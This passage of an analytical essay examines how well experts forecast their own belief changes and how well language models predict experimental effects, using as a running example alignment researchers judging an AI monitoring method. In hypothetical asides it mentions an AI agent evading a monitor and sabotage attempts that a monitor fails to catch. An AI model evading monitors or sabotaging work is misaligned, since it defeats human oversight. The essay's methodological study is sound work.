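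All of this concerns averages, and an average forecast can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are not. If one psychologist predicts 10% and later says 50%, and another predicts 50% and later says 10%, their average forecast matches their average later answer exactly, though each was wrong by 40 points.

### Why an ideal Bayesian would forecast badly

To work out how far each psychologist should have moved, McDiarmid turned her first answers into a bell curve. Suppose she thought the effect was about $d = 0.25$ and gave an 85% chance that it was above 0.1. A normal distribution fits those answers if its standard deviation is 0.145. The replication then finds $d = 0.05$, with a standard error of 0.05. By the formula for learning rates, she should move

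$$\lambda = \frac{0.145^2}{0.145^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.89$$

of the way from 0.25 to 0.05, which brings her estimate to about 0.07. The probability that the effect is above 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

Psychologists changed their estimates less than the model predicted. When the evidence should have lowered their estimates, the model predicted a mean of 5%, but their actual mean was 28%. They may have had good reasons, because the model assumes that the replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative could reasonably answer $0.4 \times 63 + 0.6 \times 5 \approx 28\%$. But even when psychologists rated the replication as high in quality and only slightly different from the original, their mean was 17%, compared with the model's 4%.

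A Predictor based on ideal Bayesian updating would have missed the psychologists' mean answers by 23 points in one direction and 17 in the other. The psychologists' self-forecasts missed by 3 and 10 points, respectively.

Shrinking every Bayesian forecast by a fixed amount wouldn't solve this, because other scientists seem to overreact. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) questioned scientists contributing to one or more of six replication projects. The scientists stated their belief in the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing the results from all the laboratories. The 214 scientists in the sample changed their beliefs more than the data justified. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the estimated effect made little difference.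 This resembles the penalty economists gave to null results. A correction fitted to the psychologists who read summaries would have worsened forecasts for the scientists who ran replications.

Having a stake in a finding seemed to do little to make experts resist evidence against it. McDiarmid asked the psychologists to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Among those who started out equally confident, each step up the scale went with a final answer only about 2 points higher after disappointing evidence. In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the published article, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) also note that personal investment did not undermine updating. But most of these psychologists were probably judging other people's work, and a researcher who has spent three years building monitors has more to lose from R.

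### The Active Site trial

Experts on biological risk have made similar forecasts about an AI experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models available in mid-2025. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with language models had completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

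Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 people before they knew the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

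Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%.

The institute had also asked for conditional forecasts. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and estimated the risk of an outbreak for each of several possible results.

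| Success rate in the imagined repeat | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with language models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

By these figures, someone who had expected about 25% to succeed with language models and then learned that only 5% did should have cut her risk estimate by more than half. The median estimate actually fell by a third. Both changes are decreases, but their sizes are hard to compare because the conditional forecasts are about newer models. A poor result from those would be stronger evidence that language models don't help novices than the same result from 2025 models.

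The medians don't fit together either. The median forecast of the success rate was 27% and the median risk estimate was 0.3%, yet the median risk estimate conditional on a success rate of 25% was 0.7%. Different people can be at the median on different questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Checking this would require comparing each person's conditional forecast with their own later revision, but Parry and colleagues give only the medians. They also don't specify whether the conditional forecasts they report come from the first survey or the second. Forecasts from the second survey can't count as predictions of how people would react to the trial, because they had already reacted by then.

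Medians can be a misleading summary of the revisions. Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median change was therefore zero, even though the median forecast fell by a third. A Predictor that forecast no change for the typical respondent would have been right, and so would one that forecast a one-third fall in the median.

People also revised their risk forecasts much less than their forecasts of whether novices could complete a full protocol for producing a virus. The trial directly tested novices' laboratory skills, but an outbreak also depends on many things it did not test.

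In an earlier survey, from 2025, the institute asked experts how biological risk would change if AI models reached a certain level of ability. Reports that models had reached that level soon followed. To test the conditional forecasts, someone still has to ask the same experts what they now think the risk is.

### What a second survey leaves open

Neither the psychologists nor the biorisk respondents included a control group that answered twice without learning the results. (McDiarmid's "control" group skipped the predictions but read the replication results like everyone else.) Let $Y_1$ be a person's first answer, and let $Y_2(1)$ and $Y_2(0)$ be the second answers she would give with and without the evidence. Then

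$$E[Y_2(1) - Y_1] = E[Y_2(1) - Y_2(0)] + E[Y_2(0) - Y_1].$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the evidence, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. A before-and-after survey measures only their sum.

Suppose alignment researchers say in January that the monitoring method has a 60% chance of being adequate, and they predict that reading R will lower their answer by 12 points. In March, an AI agent evades a monitor at some company, and that news alone would lower their answer to 55%. They read R in April and then say 48%. The before-and-after survey would make their prediction look perfect, even though R lowered their answer by only 7 points.

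Before the second survey, the biorisk respondents had three months to read other news, and they also saw one another's forecasts. Their answers ended up much closer together. Someone who started at 1% might have come down only because the group's median was 0.3%. But if everybody had just moved towards the median, the median would have stayed the same, so its fall is better evidence that the trial mattered. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for 26 falls against 9 rises. If each of those 35 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000. News, or extra respect for the superforecasters' numbers, could still explain the fall.

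The institute could have separated these causes by randomly splitting the respondents into three equal groups. It could have told the first group only the trial's result, told the second the result and the other forecasts, and asked the third again before telling them anything.

Careless errors in the psychologists' answers are a less obvious problem. Suppose one of them typed 90% for a finding that she would normally have put at 70%. Her error makes it more likely that the replication will count as a reason to lower her probability, and she would probably have given a lower number the second time anyway. She also made her self-forecast in the same sitting, perhaps with the same inflated confidence. Such errors would make people appear to move further than they had predicted, both up and down, as McDiarmid found. They can hardly explain a fall of 35 points, but they might explain some of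 the 10 points by which the psychologists underestimated their rises.

In McDiarmid's study, 482 psychologists did not accept the invitation to take the second survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in replications.

### Asking for two answers instead of a change

Randomized experiments provide a benchmark for checking people's reports of how their own views changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, used such experiments to test a common poll question, which asks whether a piece of news made people more or less supportive of a politician or policy. For example, in a 2017 poll about allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, 29% of the Alabama voters surveyed said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think many of these voters meant that they supported him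 anyway. When people in their experiments could first state how much they supported something, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points.

In their alternative, the counterfactual format, people say how much they support the politician, and then how they would have answered if they hadn't known the news. The difference between the answers is the change they believe the news caused.

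Graham and Coppock compared the usual question and the counterfactual format with randomized estimates for ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. The usual question gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of the 20 comparisons, slightly worse than chance. The counterfactual format gave the wrong direction in 3, though its estimates differed significantly from the randomized ones in 6. According to a later *Errata* note, neither estimate was distinguishable from zero in two of the three cases with the wrong direction. The third concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague accused of sexual harassment.

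| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Change in support by the counterfactual format (7-point scale) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Change in support by the randomized estimate | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The accusation hurt Cornish among Republicans, probably because there was little Democratic support to lose. The first row wrongly suggests that the damage was mainly among Democrats. The counterfactual format gave the right party but only about half the actual loss.

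The conjoint task described earlier asked, "Would this study change your view of whether the monitoring method is adequate?" Questions of that kind did badly here. Researchers who already distrust the method might answer "yes" to a damning study just to express their distrust. It would be safer to ask them how probable they think it is that the method is adequate, both now and after reading the study, and to compare the two answers. McDiarmid and the Forecasting Research Institute both asked for probabilities in this way, which may have helped the psychologists foresee their changes as well as they did.

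Asking people how they would respond to each of two outcomes doesn't always predict their response, even when they are asked beforehand rather than afterward. Before the verdict in Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York in 2024, about 10% of his supporters in a large survey panel said they would vote for him if the jury found him not guilty, but not if it found him guilty. After the guilty verdict, his support in the panel barely changed, even among those voters. They had been less steady supporters all along, so their answers seem to have reflected lukewarm support rather than support that depended on the verdict.

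The difference between two conditional answers also isn't the change from a person's current view. Suppose a researcher would say 70% if the monitor caught 95% of sabotage attempts and 40% if it caught 60%. Those answers are 30 points apart, but if she thinks the two results are equally likely, her answer today should be $0.5 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 40 = 55\%$, and the bad result would lower it by only 15 points. If she gave "30 points" as her self-forecast, she would seem to have greatly exaggerated the change, when she had actually reported the difference between her two conditional answers.

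### Testing the Predictor against the experts

An experiment with R could collect self-forecasts with little extra work. After members of the control group answer the adequacy question, the survey can ask what they would say if the monitor had caught 60%, 80% or 95% of the planted attempts. These later questions can't affect their first answers and don't reveal which figure is real. The treatment group reads the real result, and because the groups are randomly assigned, its answers can serve as the benchmark for both the self-forecasts and the Predictor.

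Suppose the control group averages 60% and the treatment group 48%, and the control group's average self-forecast for the real figure was 45%. The experts predicted a fall of 15 points and missed the estimated effect by 3. A Predictor that forecast −20 would have done better than a forecast of no change, but the company would have learned more by asking the experts. The average of 50 self-forecasts is hard to beat because individual experts' errors partly cancel out.

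Self-forecasts only work, though, if the experimenter can describe the evidence without revealing it. This is easy with a catch rate or an effect size, because the experimenter can ask about the real number along with several invented ones. It is much harder with an argument. A researcher who is told that the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches has already heard the argument, so her answer is a reaction rather than a forecast. Asking how she would respond to "a convincing argument that the method is inadequate" doesn't help, because she can't tell how convincing she would find it. A Predictor can read the argument before any expert does, but there is no comparable self-forecast to compare its prediction with. To find out whether the prediction was right, the experimenter has to show the argument to some of the experts.

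## How well language models predict responses to experiments

Researchers have compared language models' predictions with the results of hundreds of experiments. The models usually get the direction of an effect right but often exaggerate its size. Nearly all of these experiments studied members of the public, so there is much less evidence on how well models predict experts' responses.

### Simulated respondents and direct forecasts

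A language model can be used to predict an effect by simulating the respondents. For R, the experimenter would describe an invented alignment researcher to the model, with details such as age, employer and specialty, and ask how that person would answer the adequacy question. The experimenter would then ask again with R placed before the question, repeat both steps for many invented researchers, and subtract the average answer without R from the average with it. If the simulated answers average 62% without R and 46% with it, the predicted effect is −16 points.

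Simulated respondents cost almost nothing, so an experimenter can create thousands of them and measure a model's average answers precisely. With 2,500 simulated researchers in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the predicted effect is only about 0.4 points. But if the model overestimates the effect by 4 points, adding more simulated researchers won't reduce that error.

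Researchers can also describe the whole experiment to a model and ask it to predict the effect directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87). The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so a good result for one model may not hold for another. The experts were forecasting other people's responses, so their accuracy doesn't show how predictable experts' own responses are.

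*The AI interviewer* mentions a broader test by Chen and colleagues, in which a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the number of experiments as 319 and adds that the model did worse on studies about gender and on studies outside Western countries. The accuracy percentage doesn't show how far off the predicted effect sizes were.

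The same model can give different answers when it simulates respondents and when it forecasts the effect directly. A simulated respondent gets only the material a real respondent would see, while a model that forecasts the effect gets both versions of the survey and can draw on what similar experiments have found. The sealed file should therefore include the method, the exact prompts and the model version.

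### Seventy experiments on the American public

In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a large test of simulated respondents in *Nature*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 the texts from each experiment, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants. Each profile listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to a report in the German newspaper taz, *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*.

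The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper with slightly different data. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and models that anyone can download also did well.

Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their results. The correlation for these studies was still high, at 0.90 in the earlier version. Recall of published results is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy, although a new study can still use a familiar kind of message. A fair test of a newer model would need new experiments, because the results of the 70 experiments are now widely available and may be in its training data.

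GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models may do better or worse at this task. The respondents were also ordinary Americans, which is a bigger limitation for the running example. Most had probably thought little about the topic of the message they read, whereas an alignment researcher who reads R may have spent years working on monitoring.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. Human forecasters made the same mistake, according to taz. Exaggeration by a factor of two is enough to make the raw predictions worthless. Let $p$ be a predicted effect and $\tau$ the true one. If the calibration slope is 0.5 and the line passes through zero, then $E[p\tau] = \tfrac{1}{2}E[p^2]$, and the mean squared error is

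$$E[(p - \tau)^2] = E[p^2] - 2E[p\tau] + E[\tau^2] = E[\tau^2],$$

which is the same as the error from forecasting no change every time. The skill is therefore zero. If the researcher halves every prediction, the skill rises to roughly the square of the correlation, or 0.72 for a correlation of 0.85.

The right correction probably depends on the model and the respondents. *LLMs in the Lab* compared simulations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with real data from a maths reasoning task and a social judgment task. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size and Perplexity came closest. Results from the audience survey at Harvard suggest that experts may react less to arguments than the public does. If so, halving the predicted effects might not be enough for alignment researchers.

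Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason is that treatments in a megastudy often have the same goal and similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. Suppose a model's predictions are typically off by 3 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is $5/\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2} = 0.86$. If the standard deviation is only 1.5 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. taz adds that the megastudies included field experiments, and behaviour outside a survey may be harder to predict.

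The correlation in a test on alignment researchers would depend heavily on which results the experimenter included. Mixing trivial and dramatic findings would raise it. A company that wants to know which of three similar findings would worry researchers most should expect much less accurate predictions from the Predictor.

Bickley reports that the average of GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, and that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for others. Ashokkumar and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine, because someone could use such predictions to choose harmful messages. An accurate Predictor of alignment researchers would carry a similar risk. A company could write twenty summaries of the same evidence, use the Predictor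 to find the one that would raise researchers' confidence most, and publish it.

### Effects where people showed none

Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The simulations reproduced 73% or 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, according to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). But *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that the simulated effect sizes correlated with the human ones at only about 0.5, and that up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant among people were significant in the simulations.

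Suppose a company has 100 new results about monitoring, of which 60 would change researchers' answers and 40 would not. A model with the highest rates of both true and false positives would predict an effect for about 49 of the 60 and 33 of the 40. About 60% of those 82 predictions would be correct, but 60% of all the results have an effect anyway, so the company would learn nothing when the model predicts one. This calculation may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the two rates may come from different models and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect real effects.

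Simulated respondents also tend to vary less than real people, a known flaw (Stanford University, 2025) that makes significant results easier to get. If simulated researchers' answers have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 50 falls from 3 points to 1. A 2.5-point difference caused by a quirk of the prompt is then significant. Adding more simulated researchers makes even smaller differences of this kind significant.

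It is therefore better to score predictions of an effect's size than predictions that it will be significant. A test should also include some material that probably won't change anyone's mind, like the AI Impacts argument about music. A Predictor that forecasts large effects for everything would do badly on that material.

Models have more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The simulations by Cui and colleagues reproduced between 46% and 63% of them. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from published media research but only 6 of 22 interactions. Part of this gap comes from the original studies, since interactions take larger samples to detect and human replications often fail to find them as well. Many useful claims about experts are interactions, such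 as "R will lower non-specialists' confidence more than specialists'" and "replication matters more for company studies than for university studies." A good record on average effects isn't much evidence that a Predictor will get these right.

### When a prompt changes more than the treatment

A simulated experiment can give wrong results even if the experimenter changes only one detail of the prompt. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this problem with simulated shoppers, using a real experiment with 40 products as the benchmark. In such a simulation, the experimenter varies the price in the prompt and asks whether the shopper would buy. The prompt leaves out many other details, such as the shopper's income, the type of shop and the prices of competing products, and the model may fill them in differently when the price changes. For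 example, a high price for a bottle of water might make an airport a more likely setting, and people in airports buy expensive water. The simulated effect of the price then includes the effect of the change in setting. Gui and Toubia found that this can produce implausible results.

Something similar could happen with R. Suppose a prompt says only that someone is an alignment researcher, and the model treats this person as equally likely to be a sceptic who would answer 40% or an optimist who would answer 70%. Its average answer without R is 55%. R would lower either person's answer by 12 points. But when the prompt says that the researcher has read a paper about a monitor's failures, a sceptic becomes more likely, because sceptics read more papers of that kind. If the probability of a sceptic rises to 70%, the average answer is

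$$0.7 \times 28 + 0.3 \times 58 = 37\%.$$

The predicted effect is −18 points instead of −12. In general, if $u$ stands for everything the prompt leaves open, a randomized experiment estimates the first of these averages, but the model may calculate the second:

$$\sum_u P(u)\,E[Y \mid R, u] \qquad\qquad \sum_u P(u \mid R)\,E[Y \mid R, u]$$

This is the error from comparing readers of R with non-readers, except that the readers are imaginary.

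Adding details to the prompt, such as the researcher's specialty and previous opinion, could help, but Gui and Toubia warn that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, a simulated shopper whose prompt includes her income may base her choice of drink on it, even though a real shopper may hardly think about her income when making that choice.

They recommend telling the model about the experiment's design instead, which they call unblinding. The prompt would remove an ambiguity for the model by explaining that the experimenter randomly chose which researchers read R, so having read it gives no clue about a person's earlier views. Human respondents usually don't get this information because it could cause demand effects.

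A good simulation should reproduce some inferences of this kind. The economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues, for example, assumed that null results were less precise, and that assumption was part of their real reaction. The simulation is wrong when the model's assumptions change for things that random assignment holds fixed, such as who the respondent is and what she believed beforehand.

### Training on past experiments

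Experimenters can also train a model on the answers people gave in earlier experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict individual answers. On studies not used in training, the trained model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the original model did and 15% better than GPT-4o.

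The gain was 71% when the model was trained on some conditions of a study and tested on other conditions of the same study. For alignment researchers, this suggests collecting reactions to ten results about monitoring and training a model on them before it predicts the reaction to an eleventh. But the model can also learn from those reactions how the group usually answers the question, so some of the 71% may come from better predictions of the usual answer rather than of the change a result causes. A developer should check that training also improves the predicted changes, and should test this on results from papers left out of the training data.

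Training a language model to follow instructions or reason step by step can make it worse at predicting people's answers in experiments. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study by Binz and colleagues, who assembled about 26 million answers from roughly 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict the next word of a text, with versions that had this further training. Base models predicted the participants' answers better in nearly every comparison, and the reasoning versions did worst. Within the Qwen family of models, the gap between base models and the further-trained versions grew with each generation.

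Binz and colleagues suggest that the extra training pushes models towards helpful or correct answers and away from what people really say. If so, a Predictor never trained as an assistant, such as the one LawZero proposes, might simulate people better. But the study measured how well models predict people's answers, not how well they predict treatment effects. A reasoning model could imitate respondents poorly and still be good at forecasting an effect directly.

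Newer models are still unreliable at predicting individuals' responses. A September 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* tested how well 27 models, including GPT-5.2, predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to 56 social media posts. According to a Brazilian press report, Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 79.3% of the time. The best models did better than chance on the simpler question of whether a person would like or dislike a post, with a balanced accuracy of about 65.5% (the average of the success rates for likes and dislikes, where 50% is chance). Giving the models more information about each person hardly helped.

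Some studies of "digital twins", simulations of particular people, have more encouraging headline results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes one in which researchers interviewed 1,000 people and built a twin of each. The twins were 85% as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as the people were at repeating those answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the twins get 68% right. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not reproduce the views of the people they copied. Alignment researchers publish more of their opinions than most people do, so their twins might be more accurate, but someone would have to test this.

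### The judges and the sympathetic defendant

Experts might be easier to predict than the public if they follow the rules of their profession, but an experiment with judges gives reason to doubt that they do. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case. They randomly varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. According to legal textbooks, judges should follow precedent and ignore their feelings about the defendant.

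Posner and Saran (2025) later gave the same case to GPT-4o and reported the results in *Judge AI*.

| Detail that varied | Federal judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | No clear effect | Strong effect |
| Sympathy for the defendant | Strong effect | No clear effect |

GPT-4o behaved as the textbook recommends but the judges did not, so its answers would have predicted the judges' decisions less accurately than a forecast that sympathy and precedent had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sympathy changed the judges' decisions by 30 points and precedent by nothing, while GPT-4o's answers implied a 30-point effect of precedent and none of sympathy. The squared errors would add up to $30^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}800$, compared with 900 for the no-effect forecast, which gives a skill of −1.

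The comparison between GPT-4o and human judges is limited because the experiment included few judges and may have missed a modest effect of precedent. Posner and Saran were also mainly asking whether a model could do a judge's job. A model asked to predict what federal judges would do might answer differently, especially if its training data included accounts of the original experiment. Posner and Saran did try prompts that might make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, with little success.

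Other evidence suggests that models tend to respond more rationally than people do. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* describes experiments on economic decisions in which the framing of a choice affected models less than it usually affects people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* notes that models often fit theories of rational behaviour better than people do.

A model with the same tendency could make predictable errors about alignment researchers by failing to anticipate their mistakes. It might forecast that they will pay close attention to the number of sabotage attempts in a test and ignore who ran it, because good researchers are supposed to. If they trust a famous author or distrust a particular company, the forecast will be wrong. A very capable model might also notice a subtle flaw in R and predict that researchers will dismiss the result, when most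 of them would read the two-page summary and miss the flaw.

### Economists, physicians and AI researchers

No published study appears to have simulated economists, physicians, peer reviewers or AI researchers in a randomized experiment and compared the predicted effects with their real reactions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* mentions scholars who hope to use simulations to study elites and other groups that are hard to recruit. Simulation would save the most effort with these groups, but they also have the least data to check it against. The paper argues that success in one setting can't guarantee that a simulation will be free of systematic errors in another.

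Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, found that models have a lot of useful information about some economic variables and much less about others. A high correlation on American survey experiments is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict alignment researchers' responses.

The tests closest to alignment research measure agreement with experts' preferences. Most frontier models do poorly on TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals. This is discouraging, because a model that can't tell which proposal researchers prefer may also struggle to tell which result would worry them. But choosing between two good proposals could be harder than predicting how researchers would react to a monitor that missed 40% of sabotage attempts, so models that do poorly on TASTE might still predict such reactions.

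An easy first step would be to use existing experiments on experts. An experimenter could give a model the study descriptions that Chopra and colleagues showed to economists and test whether it predicts the economists' ratings, then do the same with the drug trial abstracts that physicians and psychiatrists read. The economists and psychiatrists reacted to null results in opposite ways, so a model that applied one rule to every profession would get one of these groups wrong.

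Current models' training data probably includes these papers, which makes it hard to test how well the models predict the results. An older model whose training data ended before publication would give a cleaner test, but nobody would now use that model as a Predictor. The experimenter could change the invented drugs and the effect sizes to make the studies harder to recognise, but a model could still reproduce the general finding from its training data. For current models, the most convincing evidence would come from sealed forecasts of new experiments on experts. Such experiments could also combine the forecasts with the experts' own answers to get more precise estimates, an approach described in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026).

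## How many experts are needed and what it costs

An experiment with 50 researchers in each group can easily show that R changes opinions, but it measures the change too roughly to detect a 5-point error in a forecast. Detecting such errors takes more researchers, and the field may not have enough who are willing to take part.

### Telling 12 points from 7

In the running example, answers within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the estimated effect has a standard error of 3 points. If the true effect is −12, the experiment has a 98% chance of finding a significant difference from zero. But if the true effect is −7, the Predictor's forecast of −12 is off by 5 points, and the experiment has only a 38% chance of detecting that error.

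Researchers call this chance the power of the experiment and usually want it to be at least 80%. By the usual 5% standard, an estimate contradicts a forecast if the two are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the forecast and the true effect, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of researchers in each group, then

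$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 15$ and $\Delta = 5$, this gives about 141 researchers per group, or 282 in all. Adjusting for prior beliefs that correlate at 0.8 with the later answers, as in the earlier example, cuts the required number to $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of that.

| Difference to detect | Researchers per group | With priors that correlate at 0.8 |
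|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 25 | 9 |
| 5 points | 141 | 51 |
| 2 points | 883 | 318 |

The correlation of 0.8 is a guess. If it were 0.5, the experiment would still need 106 researchers per group to detect a 5-point error. An experimenter can measure the correlation in advance by asking a few researchers the adequacy question twice, without showing them R. A test that pools many questions needs fewer researchers per question, because chance errors partly average out.

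### How many researchers would answer

By one count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. The count left out some university groups and included people who work on security or evaluations, so a list of alignment researchers could have more or fewer than 600 names.

Surveys of AI researchers in general suggest how many people on such a list would take part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recruited people face to face at conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) and the 2023 survey by AI Impacts contacted authors of conference papers. LEAP, the expert panel mentioned earlier, asked experts to complete monthly surveys for a year, a much larger commitment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel recruited them.

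| Survey | Share who took part | Same share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | 40% | 242 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 20% | 120 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | 90 |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | 7% | 42 |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 6% | 37 |

The 40% is the share who finished the survey among people who had already agreed to receive it. It overstates the response rate because it leaves out everyone who refused on the spot. A large survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists in AI reliability and security about research priorities, got only 53 responses despite extensive outreach, and suggests paying participants next time.

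Alignment researchers may be more willing than most experts to take part. Murphy and colleagues recorded which experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. This group made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, so its members joined at about twice the average rate. If alignment researchers joined LEAP at twice its average rate, 14% would join, or 84 out of 600, which is fewer than the 102 needed to detect a 5-point error even with good priors.

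LEAP could not supply enough alignment researchers. At most about 95 of its 339 experts could be alignment researchers, since roughly that many fall into the effective altruism category, and many of those probably work on policy. The panel might still be useful for testing forecasts about AI experts more broadly. Its ninth survey covered catastrophic risk, cybercrime and other dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, so a question about monitoring would fit in.

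The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the answers of underrepresented groups more weight, which made little difference to the overall results. But weighting makes the results less precise. If 8% of the answers count as 18%, random errors in those answers matter more, and 102 researchers give only about as much precision as 90 would without weights. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how tired people are of surveys.

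It may be better to draw 250 researchers at random and work hard to persuade them to take part than to email all 600. If 40% of the 250 agree, the experimenter gets 100 people, about as many as a 17% response from the whole list would give. The higher response rate leaves less room for self-selection, and the other 350 researchers still haven't seen R.

### A budget for one question and for thirty

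LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per survey. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, or about $227 an hour. The real rate is probably lower, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page to look something up. Superforecasters got half as much per survey and took about twice as long, so they earned about $56 an hour. Members of the public earned about $14 an hour.

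Suppose 102 alignment researchers take part and are paid the experts' rate. Everyone spends five minutes answering questions, and the 51 people in the treatment group also spend either ten minutes or ten hours studying the material.

| | One question | Thirty questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute treatment | 17 hours, $3,900 | 510 hours, $116,000 |
| Ten-hour treatment | 519 hours, $118,000 | 15,555 hours, $3.5 million |

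If the control group has to read something equally long, the ten-hour experiments cost almost twice as much. The table also leaves out the salaries of the people who write the summaries, recruit researchers and analyse the answers. Those salaries would probably exceed $3,900 even for the smallest experiment.

Thirty short treatments are affordable. The same 102 researchers could do all of them, assigned by a new coin flip for each result. Each researcher would spend about five hours, equal to seven surveys of the length LEAP's experts are used to, and earn about $1,140.

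Thirty long treatments would be harder to run, even for a company that can easily spare $3.5 million. If only 90 researchers are willing to take part, 15,555 hours comes to more than four weeks of full-time work for each of them. Many would otherwise spend that time on alignment research, so the test would take a noticeable amount of time away from the work it is meant to support. The hourly rate might also have to be higher, because someone who gladly answers a short survey for $38 might not give up ten hours for $2,270.

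Several results on the same subject can share a control group. Three separate experiments with 51 people per group need 306 participations, while three treatment groups and one control group need 204. But the three estimates are then no longer independent. If the control group happens to contain too many optimists, all three results will seem to lower confidence more than they do.

### What an experiment uses up

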